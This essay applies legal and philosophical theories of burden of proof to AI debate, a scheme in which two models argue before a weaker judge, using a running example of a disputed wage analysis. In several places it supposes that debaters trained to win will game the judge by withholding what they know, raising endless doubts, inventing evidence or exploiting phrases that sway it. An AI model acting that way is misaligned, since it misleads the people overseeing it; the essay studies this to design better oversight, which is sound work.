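# Burden of proof and the cost of refutation: rules for judging debates between people and between AI systems

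## What a burden of proof is, and why refuting can cost more than asserting

A burden of proof is the obligation to support a claim, together with the rule that the side bearing it loses if the support falls short. In a criminal trial, the standard example, the prosecution has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and the defence can win without proving anything, by showing that the prosecution's argument is weak. Arguments outside the courtroom have burdens of proof too, but people rarely state them in advance and often argue about who bears them.

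Burdens of proof exist because judges are often uncertain, a connection that Solum (1994), in *You Prove It! Why Should I?*, calls "familiar and powerful". A burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence doesn't settle the question, so a judge who already knew the answer wouldn't need one. It also determines who has to do the work, which is often unequal. Refuting an argument can take many times the effort of making it, so whoever writes the rules for a judge is deciding, among other things, which side has to spend more effort.

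Suppose an AI system submits a 100-step statistical analysis concluding that a training programme raised wages, and a second AI system says the conclusion is wrong. The judge, who might be an official deciding whether to keep paying for the programme, has to choose between them and cannot redo the analysis. Some steps are routine, such as merging two files of wage records, but competent statisticians disagree about others, such as which untrained workers to compare the trainees with. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, use a similar case, an AI agent that carries out a research project in quantitative social science. They point out that such a project involves many small decisions, each with several plausible options, and that even an expert would struggle to judge the finished product directly.

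### Proponents, critics and commitments

Walton's *Burden of Proof* (1988) defines the burden as an allocation in a reasoned dialogue that sets how strong an argument one side needs to persuade the other. A reasoned dialogue has five parts: two sides, moves, commitments, rules and a goal.

The proponent puts forward and defends a claim, and the critic doubts or attacks it. In the wage case, the proponent is the first AI system. The two sides take turns making moves, normally questions or replies. Each side builds up a set of commitments, which are propositions that it has asserted or granted and that the other side may hold it to. The rules determine when a proposition enters that set and when it may leave. The goal determines what counts as a successful end. When the goal is persuasion, Walton requires each side to prove its thesis using only premises that the other side has accepted, which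 makes concessions valuable. For example, the proponent can build on the wage records if the critic has granted that they are accurate, but otherwise has to defend the records too.

A critic can deny a claim or only doubt the proof offered for it, and denial carries the heavier burden. In what Walton calls a dispute, the two sides defend opposite theses and both have something to prove. In a weaker kind of opposition, the critic only casts doubt on the proponent's attempts at proof, and the burden falls entirely on the proponent. The critic of the wage analysis says that the conclusion is wrong. Taken literally, this is a denial, so the critic must give some reason to think that the programme did not raise wages. If it had said only that the analysis fails to establish the conclusion, it would have much less to show. People confuse these two statements all the time, and there is no reason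 to expect AI systems to be more careful unless the rules make them choose one.

Walton distinguishes the burden that the rules set for the whole dialogue from the smaller burdens that arise at single moves. The proponent's overall burden is to show that the programme raised wages. If the critic asks why the analysis leaves out workers who changed jobs, the proponent also takes on a local burden to support that step. A long argument can create many local burdens.

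A presumption is a claim that stands without proof until someone gives sufficient reason against it. In Walton's legal example, a court may presume that a person who disappeared without explanation more than seven years ago is dead, until evidence turns up that the person is alive. Outside the law, *The burden of criticism* (van Laar and Krabbe, 2011) treats presumptions as concessions that a participant may take back, but only by explaining why. Its examples include assumptions that everyone in a discipline accepts by taking part in it. In the wage case, "the statistics office recorded the wages correctly" would plausibly be a presumption.

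Finally, the judge needs a default verdict, which is the decision to give when neither side has shown enough. In a criminal trial it is acquittal. Rhode (2017), in *The Burden of Proof in Philosophical Persuasion Dialogue*, explains that a court needs a default because it cannot wait for conclusive proof. A defendant who waits for years, perhaps in custody, has in effect already been punished. An official who has to sign a budget also can't leave a question open for another century, as philosophers can with little harm. Walton goes further and argues that the burden of proof is the only defence against the complaint that arguments on controversial matters go back and forth for ever. Once the rules have fixed a burden, the judge can check after a finite number of moves whether the proponent has met it.

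A default verdict settles what to do without establishing what is true. If the judge declines to accept the wage analysis, the programme may still have changed wages.

### Two AI systems and a weaker judge

AI debate is a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two models argue about an answer in front of a judge, either a person or a weaker model, who knows less than they do. The judge picks a winner, and the developers use the verdict to train the models, so each learns to argue in whatever way wins. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes the hope that strong debaters will reduce a difficult question, step by step, to disagreements that a limited judge can resolve.

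The method comes from *AI safety via debate*, a 2018 proposal from OpenAI by Irving, Christiano and Amodei. In their version, two debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. One side's win is the other's loss. A model can improve by debating against itself, as programs had recently done in Go and chess. Since human time is expensive, a second model can learn to predict the human verdicts and judge most of the debates. After training, the system can give its answer without a debate.

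The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues said that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question. Language models in 2018 were too weak to test it in words, so the team used pictures of handwritten digits. One program argued for the true digit and another for a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels to an image classifier that saw only those pixels. Given six random pixels, the classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the two programs chose the pixels, the honest one won 74.4% of the games if the liar could change its false digit during the game, and 88.9% if the liar had to name it at the start. Requiring this commitment helped the honest program a great deal, although it also left the classifier only two digits to choose between.

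However, we can learn little from the game about the cost of refutation, because its rules made lying and refuting take the same effort. Neither program could lie about a pixel, and each revealed three.

In the wage case the judge can make two errors. False acceptance is accepting the analysis when its conclusion is wrong, and false rejection is rejecting it when its conclusion is right. Designers of debate protocols try to exclude both. Li and colleagues ask for completeness, meaning an honest proponent of a correct claim can always win, whatever the critic does. They also ask for soundness, meaning an honest critic of an incorrect claim can win with overwhelming probability, whatever the proponent does. Real judges usually have to trade one error against the other, and criminal courts do so openly. Walton notes that the law treats convicting an innocent person as the greater injustice and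 puts a heavy burden on the prosecution, even though this lets some guilty people go free.

### The cost of refuting

Refuting a claim can take more work than making it for four main reasons. A misplaced burden of proof makes one side disprove something the other side never supported. A claim that something does not exist ("no other study contradicts this one") takes a moment to make, but checking it can mean looking everywhere the thing might be. A loaded question takes a contested claim for granted, so the person answering must either concede the claim or first explain what the question assumes. In a long argument, the critic may have to check many sound steps to find the bad one.

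Walton describes a case in which the burden of proof could be put on the wrong person. A woman who no longer has her receipt tells a dry cleaner that he lost a dress she left with him and owes her compensation. He shows that his books contain no record of the dress. Suppose she replies that his books don't prove she never brought it in, and that her claim therefore stands. Her reply takes one sentence, but to answer it on her terms, he would have to prove that a delivery did not happen, perhaps by accounting for every item he took in that month. Walton regards such a reply as fallacious. In his example, the judge rules for the cleaner because the customer had to prove the delivery, which she could have done with a receipt.

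Here the right allocation of the burden solves the problem, but it helps much less with the search for a flaw. Suppose the wage analysis has a single error, at step 63, that is enough to overturn the conclusion. A critic who doesn't know where to look and checks the steps in random order will get through about fifty, on average, before reaching the bad one. The proponent may have produced that step in seconds, perhaps without knowing it was wrong. Li and colleagues give a starker example. A claim is true if most of the 99 published papers on a subject support it, and the proponent says that exactly 50 do. One bad paper among the 50 would defeat the claim, so the critic must check them all. Some arguments for wrong conclusions, known as obfuscated arguments, have a flaw that neither debater can locate, and with those the search may fail.

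Irving and colleagues make the critic's task easier than it is in competitive debating, where a speaker loses credit for leaving some of the opponent's arguments unanswered. In their game, the critic only has to expose a flaw in one argument. This makes a refutation easy to present once the critic has it, but the critic still has to find it. The judge can have difficulty too. Irving and colleagues worry about a debate of 100 statements in which the judge can follow only three at a time, so that every step looks checkable but the judge can't grasp the whole. In theory, debates can still work with such a judge, but whether real people judge well under these conditions is another empirical question.

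### The cost of answering doubts

So far the proponent has had the easy job, but a critic can reverse this by asking "why?", a one-word question that may take an afternoon to answer.

Theories of argument have tended to accept this. By custom, van Laar and Krabbe observe, proponents must give arguments on request, while critics are free, and even encouraged, to express all kinds of criticism. A bare "why?" does not commit the critic to the opposite claim, and it gives no hint of what would settle the doubt. In their example Bruce says that there is no living organism in a test tube. Wilma asks, "Why not?" Bruce answers that the tube contains no phosphorus. "Are you sure?" says Wilma. She has spent five words and asserted nothing, and Bruce now has to defend a chemical analysis as well as his original claim. (He asks her why she doubts the investigation, which van Laar and Krabbe think is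 a fair question, though what a critic owes in reply needs rules of its own.)

Rhode defends a strict rule for philosophical discussions, under which a speaker must support or retract any assertion that someone questions. But the support consists of further assertions, which Wilma could also question, and so on without end. Michael Rescorla argues in *Epistemic and dialectical regress* (2009) that this regress is not worrisome. Rhode agrees, for two reasons. The regress starts only if the questioner is persistent, and few people are. Also, a speaker who fails to satisfy a persistent questioner doesn't have to give up the belief, because what a person can establish in conversation is separate from what that person has reason to think.

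Both reasons seem right about people, but neither offers much reassurance about AI debate. A critic trained to win will presumably be as persistent as winning requires, and the proponent's private confidence in its analysis doesn't help it, because only the verdict counts. Limiting the number of statements ends the questioning but doesn't solve the problem. With 40 statements in the wage debate, the critic can use its 20 turns to ask 20 bare questions. The proponent answers some better than others, and the judge is left with many half-settled doubts and a default verdict.

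A rule that helps one side of a debate tends to hurt the other. Suppose the judge counts every step that the critic questions as failed unless the proponent supports it to the judge's satisfaction. Flawed analyses will then rarely get through, but a sound one may be rejected too, because the critic can always ask for more support. Suppose instead that every step stands until the critic shows that it is wrong. The critic can then no longer defeat a sound analysis just by raising doubts, but an error deep in a long analysis will stand until someone does the work of finding it.

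Irving and colleagues suggest something in between. They imagine a proof thousands of pages long, in which the critic must say where the *first* mistake is. The critic can't reject one statement after another, because naming the first mistake means accepting everything before it. A critic of the wage analysis who picks step 63 has granted steps 1 to 62, and loses if step 63 holds up. This discourages idle doubt, but it also makes an honest critic's task harder. The critic may have good grounds for thinking the conclusion is wrong, and must still find the first bad step before saying so.

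## Deciding who has to prove the claim

The oldest rule for allocating a burden of proof is that whoever makes a claim must prove it. *I Don't Have Anything To Prove Here* (2002), a study of how ordinary people judge such burdens, says that under Roman law the prosecutor had to state a case and argue for it before the defendant had to answer. In the wage case, the rule seems to require the first AI system to prove its claim that the training programme raised wages.

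But the second system asserted something too, namely that the conclusion is wrong. Bodlović (2020), in *On Presumptions, Burdens of Proof, and Explanations*, points out that the slogan, taken literally, burdens both sides whenever both make claims. People who use it to burden only one side may have any of three other rules in mind: that the burden falls on whoever spoke first, on whoever disputes an accepted view, or on whoever makes a positive claim. (The usual argument for burdening positive claims is that nobody can prove a negative, which several philosophers deny.)

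These rules can easily give different results. If the critic had opened the debate by saying that the programme did nothing for wages, and the proponent had replied with its 100-step argument, a rule that the first speaker has the burden of proof would place it on the critic, even though neither system's evidence would have changed. Developers choose which AI system opens a debate, so under this rule they could unintentionally decide close cases.

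### Presumptions and who holds them

Richard Whately, whose nineteenth-century textbook *Elements of Rhetoric* influenced most later writing on the subject, put the burden of proof on whoever disputes a claim that has a presumption in its favour. In the passage Bodlović quotes, Whately writes that such a claim "must stand good till some sufficient reason is adduced against it". He compared the claim to occupied ground, which the occupant keeps until someone drives him off. He did not mean that the claim is probably true.

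He also warned that speakers can lose the advantage of a presumption in their favour. As Walton retells it, they forget to point out that the other side hasn't met its burden and offer weak arguments of their own instead, like an army that could easily hold its fort but marches out to fight in the open and loses. Suppose the judge in the wage case presumes that a programme has no effect until someone shows one. The critic can then win by showing that the proponent compared the trainees with the wrong workers. If the critic also submits a hurried analysis of its own to show that wages fell, the judge may start comparing two bad analyses and find the proponent's less bad.

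This advice helps the critic but can hurt the judge, because a critic that only points out weaknesses in the proponent's case doesn't share what else it knows. A model trained to win will presumably learn to do this.

It is also unclear which side has the presumption in its favour. A statistician would start from "no effect", while many officials would start from the belief that training helps people. If the programme is already running, the critic is the one who wants to change the existing arrangement. So a rule that tells the judge to respect whatever already stands doesn't settle who has to prove the claim, and the person writing the rules has to specify which side has the presumption.

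Bodlović distinguishes two grounds for choosing a presumption. A cognitive presumption is the claim that is most plausibly true, such as "the Earth is a globe" in an argument with a member of the Flat Earth Society. A practical presumption is something people act on because they must decide soon, the evidence is uncertain, and a mistake in one direction would be worse. In his example, Mark and Alice are deciding whether to go to a party where there is about an even chance of meeting John, whom they both detest. They would rather miss a party without John than spend an evening with him, so they proceed as if he will come, although they have no particular reason to believe it. For the same kind of reason, an official could presume that the training works if cancelling useful training would do more harm than paying for another year of useless training. With a tighter budget, the official might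 presume the opposite.

Bodlović argues that the two kinds of presumption also place different burdens on a challenger, whereas on the standard view anyone who rejects a presumption takes on the burden of proof. Someone who rejects a cognitive presumption has what he calls a burden of reasoning. They must give reasons, but these can be of any kind, including an explanation, and the other side need not be ready to accept them. Rejecting a practical presumption brings a stricter burden of arguing, which requires reasons the other side can be expected to accept. He thinks that "burden of proof" properly means the burden of arguing. If so, cognitive presumptions do not, strictly speaking, shift the burden of proof.

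Defeating a cognitive presumption is also not enough to win a debate. A flat-earther who undermined the well-known evidence for a globe would leave both sides with something to prove, but would not have shown that the Earth is a disc. This distinction seems useful for a debate judge. Suppose the judge presumes that the statistics office recorded wages correctly. If the critic shows that the office changed its software halfway through the study and lost some records, the proponent now has to defend the data. But the critic has not yet shown that the wage figures are wrong, so the judge shouldn't treat the case as over.

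### Burdens on both sides

Pragma-dialectics, a theory of argument developed by Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst, gives much less protection to someone who holds a position without defending it. It treats an argument as a joint attempt to resolve a difference of opinion, and it classes any move that hinders this as a fallacy. Under its burden-of-proof rule, anyone who puts forward a standpoint must defend it on request. A dispute is non-mixed when one side only doubts the other's standpoint, and mixed when the two sides hold opposite standpoints. Bodlović quotes van Eemeren and Peter Houtlosser as saying that in a mixed dispute "each party has a burden of proof for his own standpoint".

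Pragma-dialectics accepts the intuition behind presumptions, but only as a guide to who should argue first. Someone who proposes a new plan or attacks a common opinion might reasonably go first, but the other side must still defend its own view afterwards. It commits a fallacy if it treats the question of who goes first as a question of who has to argue at all. In one of the dialogues in *I Don't Have Anything To Prove Here*, Eric wants to raise a speed limit from 120 to 150 kilometres an hour, and Peter wants to leave it alone. When Eric asks why it should stay at 120, Peter answers that Eric should explain why it should be 150. On Whately's view, Peter is sensibly relying on the presumption in favour of the existing limit, whereas in pragma-dialectics he is evading his burden of proof.

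In the study, 70 Dutch school students aged 17 and 18 rated the last speaker's move in dialogues like this one from 1 (very unreasonable) to 7 (very reasonable). Ordinary, reasonable moves averaged about 5.7. The students found evasion unreasonable whatever the subject, but less so when the speaker had a presumption on his side. However, when Anita accused Robert of cheating on her and told him to prove that he hadn't, they thought he could refuse. Pragma-dialectics makes the same exception when one side cannot get the evidence it would need. The students' view was therefore somewhere between Whately's and the theory's, although they rated only single replies and were not asked who should win the debate.

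When each side must prove its own claim, both can fail. The proponent might fail to show that the programme raised wages, and the critic might fail to show that it did not. The judge then needs a default verdict, and whichever side it favours has, in effect, the lighter burden.

### Whether uneven burdens are fair

Some philosophers doubt that one side should ever bear a heavier burden of proof when the aim is to find the truth. Tim Dare and Justine Kingsbury argued in 2008 that legitimate uneven burdens are much rarer than people suppose. *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness* (Aijaz and colleagues, 2013) sets out the sceptical case before answering it. Sceptics argue that people should believe a claim to the degree that the evidence supports it, and that evidence that makes a claim more likely makes its denial less likely by the same amount. If the wage analysis raises the judge's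 confidence that the programme worked from 50% to 60%, it lowers the judge's confidence that it did not from 50% to 40%. There seems to be no basis here for asking more of one side. And if the evidence is balanced, the judge should stay undecided rather than decide for whoever holds the presumption.

Aijaz and colleagues reply that the sceptics are right about one kind of burden, but that most other writers mean a different kind. An attitudinal burden is a requirement to *have* enough evidence for what one believes or does, while a dialectical burden is a requirement to *provide* evidence to others in a discussion.

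Attitudinal burdens, on this account, are uneven only when something besides truth is at stake. A man cleaning gutters needs evidence that a borrowed ladder is safe before he climbs it, but he can stay on the ground without evidence that the ladder is unsafe, because a fall would be far worse than dirty gutters. For a late driver at a fork in the road, "left" and "right" need equal support because a wrong turn either way would be equally bad. The wage case is like the ladder if one wrong decision about the programme would be much worse than the other, and like the fork if the two would be about equally bad.

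Dialectical burdens can be uneven even when everyone wants only the truth, because people have limited time to look for it. Aijaz and colleagues describe three situations where this happens. When a claim is already very plausible, such as that dinosaurs are extinct, the challenger should explain the challenge before anyone spends time on a defence. When a claim is outlandish, such as that the Crimean War was faked, the speaker should explain why it deserves attention. When one side already has the evidence, that side can produce it more quickly, which is why tax authorities ask taxpayers to document their income.

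I find this reply convincing for the most part, but it changes the grounds of the argument.

An uneven dialectical burden is fair because it saves effort, so its fairness in a given debate depends on how much effort each side would need. The case for it also rests partly on trust. Nobody asks a stranger to prove that his name is Chris, because people rarely lie about their names. A model trained to win arguments has not earned that trust, so a judge should be slower to excuse it from showing its evidence.

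### Putting the burden where proof is cheap

Hay and Spier (1997), in *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, analyze the burden of proof as if its only aim were to save effort. In their model, a plaintiff claims that something happened, such as a surgeon being careless, and the defendant denies it. Both know what the evidence shows and can present it. The court sees all of the evidence or none, and presenting it takes little enough effort to be worthwhile if it wins the case.

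When the plaintiff has the burden, the defendant never presents evidence, because unfavourable evidence could only hurt him and he wins without presenting favourable evidence. Whately's advice about the fort thus follows from the defendant's interests. The plaintiff presents the evidence only if it supports her, so money is spent on proof only when the event happened, whereas if the defendant has the burden, it is spent only when the event did not happen.

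The same reasoning applies to a proponent and a critic. Let p be the probability that the claim is true, c1 the proponent's cost of showing that it is true, and c0 the critic's cost of showing that it is false. The expected cost of proof is p × c1 if the proponent has the burden and (1 − p) × c0 if the critic has it. The proponent should therefore bear the burden when

p × c1 < (1 − p) × c0

which is Hay and Spier's condition with the proponent as plaintiff and the critic as defendant.

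If half of the first AI system's wage analyses are right, and it costs the system $20 of computing to prove a right one and the critic $100 to refute a wrong one, the proponent should have to prove its claims. This costs an average of 0.5 × $20 = $10 per analysis, while making the critic refute them costs 0.5 × $100 = $50. If the system improves until 90% of its analyses are right, the averages become 0.9 × $20 = $18 for the proponent and 0.1 × $100 = $10 for the critic, so the burden moves to the critic. The two costs are equal when the share of right analyses, p, is 5/6. A more reliable proponent has less to prove because it would otherwise keep paying to prove claims that are true.

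A change in costs can also change who should bear the burden. Suppose the earlier system, which is right half the time, faces a critic with a payroll file that exposes any wrong conclusion for $5. Burdening the critic now costs 0.5 × $5 = $2.50 on average, compared with $10 for burdening the proponent, so the critic should bear the burden.

Hay and Spier think that courts roughly follow this rule. Plaintiffs usually bear the burden, which makes sense if most people obey the law and producing evidence costs both sides about the same. In their example, people take due care 90% of the time and the plaintiff's costs are 50% higher than the defendant's. The plaintiff should still bear the burden unless what the court first learns about the case is more than six times as likely if the defendant was careless as if he was careful. A failed operation doesn't meet that test if the operation often fails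 even when surgeons are careful. A surgical instrument left inside the patient plausibly does, and in those cases courts make the defendant prove that he was careful. Other exceptions are explained by costs. For example, a debtor who says he has already paid must prove it, because he can produce a receipt.

Early warning signs can also move the burden in the wage case. Suppose an automatic check of the 90%-reliable system's analysis finds a fault that is ten times as common in wrong analyses as in right ones. The odds that the analysis is right fall from 9:1 to 0.9:1, a probability of about 47%. Putting the burden on the proponent would now cost about $9, and putting it on the critic would cost about $53, so the burden returns to the proponent.

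The formula counts only expense because, under Hay and Spier's assumptions, the court never makes a mistake. The side with the winning evidence presents it if it has to, and the court can infer the truth from a side's silence. Those assumptions fail for a 100-step analysis, because the critic may never find the wrong step. If the critic has the burden of proof and gives up the search, the flawed analysis is wrongly accepted, and the formula leaves out that error. Even when the search is feasible, c0 should include all the effort it takes. Hay and Spier make a similar point about plaintiffs who must sift through many of the defendant's files because only the defendant knows which ones matter.

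The burden may also affect how people behave before any dispute begins. In Hay and Spier's model, it doesn't affect how careful people are if the law demands an efficient level of care, because the court finds the careless liable and clears the careful whoever has the burden. Sanchirico (2008), in *A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens*, treats litigation mainly as a way to influence conduct and reaches a different rule: when a dispute is about one party's conduct, putting the burden on the *other* party gives the strongest incentive. Developers who use verdicts to train models are also trying to influence conduct. The wage dispute is about how well the proponent did its analysis, so Sanchirico's rule would burden the critic, even where the cost formula burdens the proponent. However, training runs are very different from lawsuits, and developers would need to test whether the incentive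 works the same way.

### A judge who can hear only a few arguments

Proof also takes up the judge's attention. Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, ask which rules serve a judge best when there is time for only two arguments. In their model, five independent facts each favour one side, and the right decision is the one that at least three facts favour. Both debaters know all five facts, and neither can lie, but each may mention only facts in its own favour. Glazer and Rubinstein count how many of the 32 possible combinations of facts lead the judge to decide wrongly.

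The first rule puts the whole burden on one debater, who speaks alone and wins by presenting two favourable facts. The judge then errs in all ten combinations in which exactly two facts favour the speaker. A better rule divides the five facts into two groups, {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5}, and requires both of the speaker's facts to come from the same group. A speaker with three favourable facts always has such a pair, but a speaker with only two has such a pair in just four of the ten combinations, so the judge makes only four errors. If both debaters speak at the same time and present one fact each, the best rule does slightly worse, with the equivalent of five errors.

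The best result comes from letting one debater speak first and the other reply. It produces three errors, with the following rule:

| Fact the first debater presents | Facts with which the second debater can win |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 |

The second debater's burden depends on what the first has said. Only fact 2 adequately answers fact 1, although facts 3, 4 and 5 carry just as much information. If the second debater answers with fact 3, the judge can infer that fact 2 was not available. Glazer and Rubinstein found a similar pattern in students' judgements. They described a debate about which of two television channels was better, in which the opponent cited an expert's report on Tuesday's programmes. The students could answer with an equally good report on Wednesday's or Thursday's programmes. About 69% of the 58 students thought Wednesday's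 was the better reply.

The table would be hard to use in practice because nobody could state it in ordinary words. When Glazer and Rubinstein allow only rules that can be described with one simple distinction, such as "answer a Far Eastern city with another Far Eastern city", the best exchange of argument and reply produces seven errors. The one-speaker rule with two groups is equally easy to describe and produces only four. So if the rules have to be simple, hearing a second side does not necessarily reduce errors.

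A different rule removes the errors. The first debater lists three facts that it says are in its favour, and the second wins only by showing that one of them is not. If the first debater has three favourable facts, it lists them and cannot lose. If it has fewer, it must include a false entry, which the second debater exposes. The judge has to examine only the disputed fact, even though the first debater has claimed all three. The same idea would suit a 100-step analysis very well if the critic knew which step was false. Glazer and Rubinstein's debaters know everything, so they don't have to search for the false entry.

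### When one side knows more

When a judge knows that a debater has the evidence, silence is easy to interpret, because a debater with good news would share it. Shin removes that certainty. In Shin (1994), in *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion*,

 an arbitrator has to decide how much a defendant should pay a plaintiff, and doesn't know how much either of them knows. Each can present genuine evidence or withhold it. As Glazer and Rubinstein summarise the result, there is an equilibrium in which both report only the news that helps them. The arbitrator can still follow a fairly simple rule, which takes into account how well informed each side is likely to be and changes as that changes.

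A calculation much simpler than Shin's model shows why the judge should decide against the better-informed side when neither side presents evidence. The judge thinks the proponent is equally likely to have chosen the right or the wrong comparison group. There is a 90% chance that the proponent has evidence settling the matter and a 50% chance that the critic does, and each presents its evidence only if it helps its own case. Neither presents any. If the group was right, this happens whenever the proponent has no evidence, which is 10% of the time. If the group was wrong, it happens whenever the critic has none, which is 50% of the time. The probability that the group was right is therefore 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5), or one in six, so the judge should decide the point against the proponent. If the proponent's and critic's chances of having evidence were swapped, the probability would be five in six.

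Silence counts more heavily against the side that probably knows more, and in that sense the better-informed side bears the burden. This depends on how much more it knows, what the judge believed beforehand, and whether the evidence is genuine. An AI debater can make things up, so the inference is safest for evidence that the judge can check, such as a file or the output of a program.

Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, compares arbitrators who hear two opposing parties with arbitrators who investigate for themselves. Hearing the parties works better, even if the arbitrator is on average as well informed as they are, because the arbitrator can allocate the burden of proof effectively. An AI debate judge knows less than the debaters, so it has even more reason to rely on them.

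### Assigned answers, or a proposer and a critic

AI debates come in two main forms, which call for different burdens of proof. In a symmetric debate, the developers assign two systems opposite answers. One must argue that the programme raised wages and the other that it did not. This is a mixed dispute, so the pragma-dialectical rule fits. Each system must defend its own answer, and speaking first does not add to its burden.

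Presumptions work less well in debates between AI systems. If the verdicts are used to train the debaters, presuming "no effect" rewards whichever system was assigned that answer. The judge can avoid this by considering only which answer has better support, and the official can still use a practical presumption when deciding about the programme. The judge also can't infer anything from the fact that a system objects, because it was assigned its side.

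If the debaters are copies of one model with the same files, neither is better informed, so Shin's reasoning gives the judge no reason to favor either side. One answer may still be easier to prove than the other. When the answers are equally likely to be right, the cost formula puts the burden on the side that could prove its answer more easily. That might be the side arguing for an effect, if one sound analysis would establish it while the other side would have to rule out every effect large enough to matter.

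In the other form, a proposer chooses its own answer and a critic looks for faults, as in the running example. If the critic only doubts the analysis, the dispute is non-mixed and the proposer has the overall burden. A critic that denies the conclusion also has a burden. Shin's reasoning usually supports putting the burden on the proposer as well, because the proposer did the work and knows what it tried and discarded.

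The cost formula is more useful here for single steps. Suppose documenting a step costs the proposer $1, and showing that a particular step is wrong costs the critic $10. If a routine merge of two files is 99% likely to be correct, putting the burden on the proposer costs $0.99 on average and putting it on the critic costs $0.10, so the step can stand until the critic objects with a reason. If a disputed choice of comparison group is 60% likely to be correct, the average cost is $0.60 with the burden on the proposer and $4 with it on the critic, so the proposer should defend the choice without waiting for an objection.

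However, a judge can't presume that the conclusion is correct just because it presumes that each step is. If each of 100 steps were 99% likely to be correct and their errors were independent, the chance that all were correct would be only about 37%. The proposer therefore keeps the overall burden of proof even when the critic has to give reasons against routine steps.

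## Setting how much proof is enough

A judge who knows that the first AI system must prove its claim about wages still needs to know how strong the proof must be and when in the debate to check it. Lawyers have long worked on both problems, and one difficulty is that people use "burden of proof" to mean several different things.

In *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof*, Prakken and Sartor (2009) distinguish three burdens of proof. The burden of production is the obligation to offer roughly enough evidence on a point for reasonable people to disagree about it. A side that offers less loses the point at once. The burden of persuasion is the obligation to convince the judge, to whatever standard applies, once all the evidence is in. The tactical burden is the need to reply now, which a side has whenever it would probably lose if the debate stopped. The law assigns the first two burdens,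 while the tactical burden depends on how the argument is going.

In their murder example, the prosecution has to produce evidence that the accused killed the victim and intended to, and has to persuade the court of both. If the accused pleads self-defence, he has to produce some evidence for it, such as a witness who says that the victim threatened him with a knife, but he doesn't have to persuade the court. Once the witness has testified, the prosecution has to persuade the court that the killing was not self-defence. If it calls a witness who says that the accused had time to run away, the defence will probably lose unless it replies. If the defence then shows that this witness was a friend of the victim, the prosecution is again at risk of losing unless it responds. Only the tactical burden moves back and forth in these exchanges, and the prosecution has the burden of persuasion throughout.

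Some lawyers, including John Henry Wigmore, who wrote a standard American treatise on evidence, have thought that the burden of production also shifts between the sides. Prakken and Sartor reply that this confuses it with the tactical burden, because a side that has produced its evidence has met its burden of production for good.

The confusion could easily mislead a debate judge. Suppose the critic in the wage case only casts doubt on the analysis, by pointing out that the untrained workers were ten years older on average than the trainees. The proponent then has to reply or it will probably lose. If it repeats the comparison with workers of the same age and finds the same rise in wages, the critic has to reply. A judge who thinks the burden of proof has shifted to the critic may demand that the critic prove the analysis wrong, which it never had to do. The critic only has to raise enough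 doubt again to leave the judge undecided, because the proponent loses if the judge is still undecided at the end.

Debaters also have to guess when they need to reply. As Gordon and Walton observe in *A Formal Model of Legal Proofs Standard and Burdens*, the parties to a trial don't know what the jury thinks so far. Developers could make an AI judge announce its current view after every turn. The debaters would then waste fewer turns on settled points, but they would also learn which phrases sway the judge, and models trained to win would presumably exploit that.

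### Whether legal burdens fit ordinary argument

Several scholars doubt that these distinctions belong outside the courts. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (Walton and Macagno, 2010) describes the dispute. Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford complained of a "hasty transference" of legal ideas to everyday conversation, which has much less structure. Fred Kauffeld blamed the formality of the courtroom model for the lack of progress in understanding burdens of proof elsewhere. Richard Gaskins objected to the legal practice itself, which he saw as a shadowy device that lets skilled advocates exploit what nobody knows. Ronald Allen replied that courts must decide without full knowledge, and that everyone in a trial knows the standards of proof in advance.

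Walton and Macagno partly defend the transfer. They think that everyday arguments, like trials, have both an overall burden and local ones, but they concede that the difference between production and tactical burdens may not matter in conversation. It matters in court because a judge can dismiss a point for lack of evidence before a jury considers it, and an everyday conversation has no judge or jury.

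Their main example comes from Wigmore. A wants M to invest in his property, B is against it, and M will invest only if he learns that it would be profitable. If M stays in doubt, he keeps his money and B gets his way, so A has the burden of persuasion even though no court is involved. B can win without saying anything, but staying silent is risky because he can't tell how strong an argument M needs, and a weak one might be enough.

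The example shows that a burden of persuasion can arise without legal rules. It does less to answer the critics' other complaint, that people in conversation rarely agree beforehand on the issue or the standard. Walton and Macagno reply that nobody could identify fallacies such as irrelevance without assuming an overall issue. But that seems to show only that theorists need the assumption, not that the speakers have agreed on an issue or a standard.

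AI debate avoids most of this dispute because its designers set the issue and the standard of proof before the debaters begin. It can also use the burden of production. A program can quickly check whether the proponent has supplied data and code that reproduce its figures, and reject the analysis if not, before the judge spends time on it. Debates could save more time by borrowing a rule from Dutch and Italian civil cases. Prakken and Sartor explain that the judge in these cases must accept a factual claim that the other side doesn't contest, even if nobody has offered evidence for it. If the critic contests three of the 100 steps, the judge could accept the other 97, but those would be only as reliable as the critic's search for errors.

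### From a scintilla to beyond reasonable doubt

A standard of proof tells the judge how strong the support must be, and courts usually define it by a state of mind, such as being convinced. In *The Carneades Model of Argument and Burden of Proof*, Gordon, Prakken and Walton (2007) define standards that a computer can apply, and they also turned their model into a program. Each standard is a test that the arguments for and against a statement either pass or fail. An argument counts only if its premises hold. The weakest standard, "scintilla of evidence", requires at least one supporting argument. "Best argument" requires a supporting argument that has priority over every opposing one. "Dialectical validity" requires at least one supporting argument and no opposing ones.

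Gordon and colleagues did not claim that these matched the standards used in courts, and they left "beyond reasonable doubt" to future research. Gordon and Walton later defined four legal standards by letting the audience, meaning the judge or jury, give each argument a weight between 0 and 1:

| Standard | What the judge requires |
|---|---|
| Scintilla of evidence | At least one argument for the claim that counts |
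| Preponderance of evidence | The strongest argument for the claim outweighs the strongest against it |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Preponderance, and the strongest argument for the claim weighs more than α and leads by more than β |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | Clear and convincing evidence, and the strongest argument against the claim weighs less than γ |

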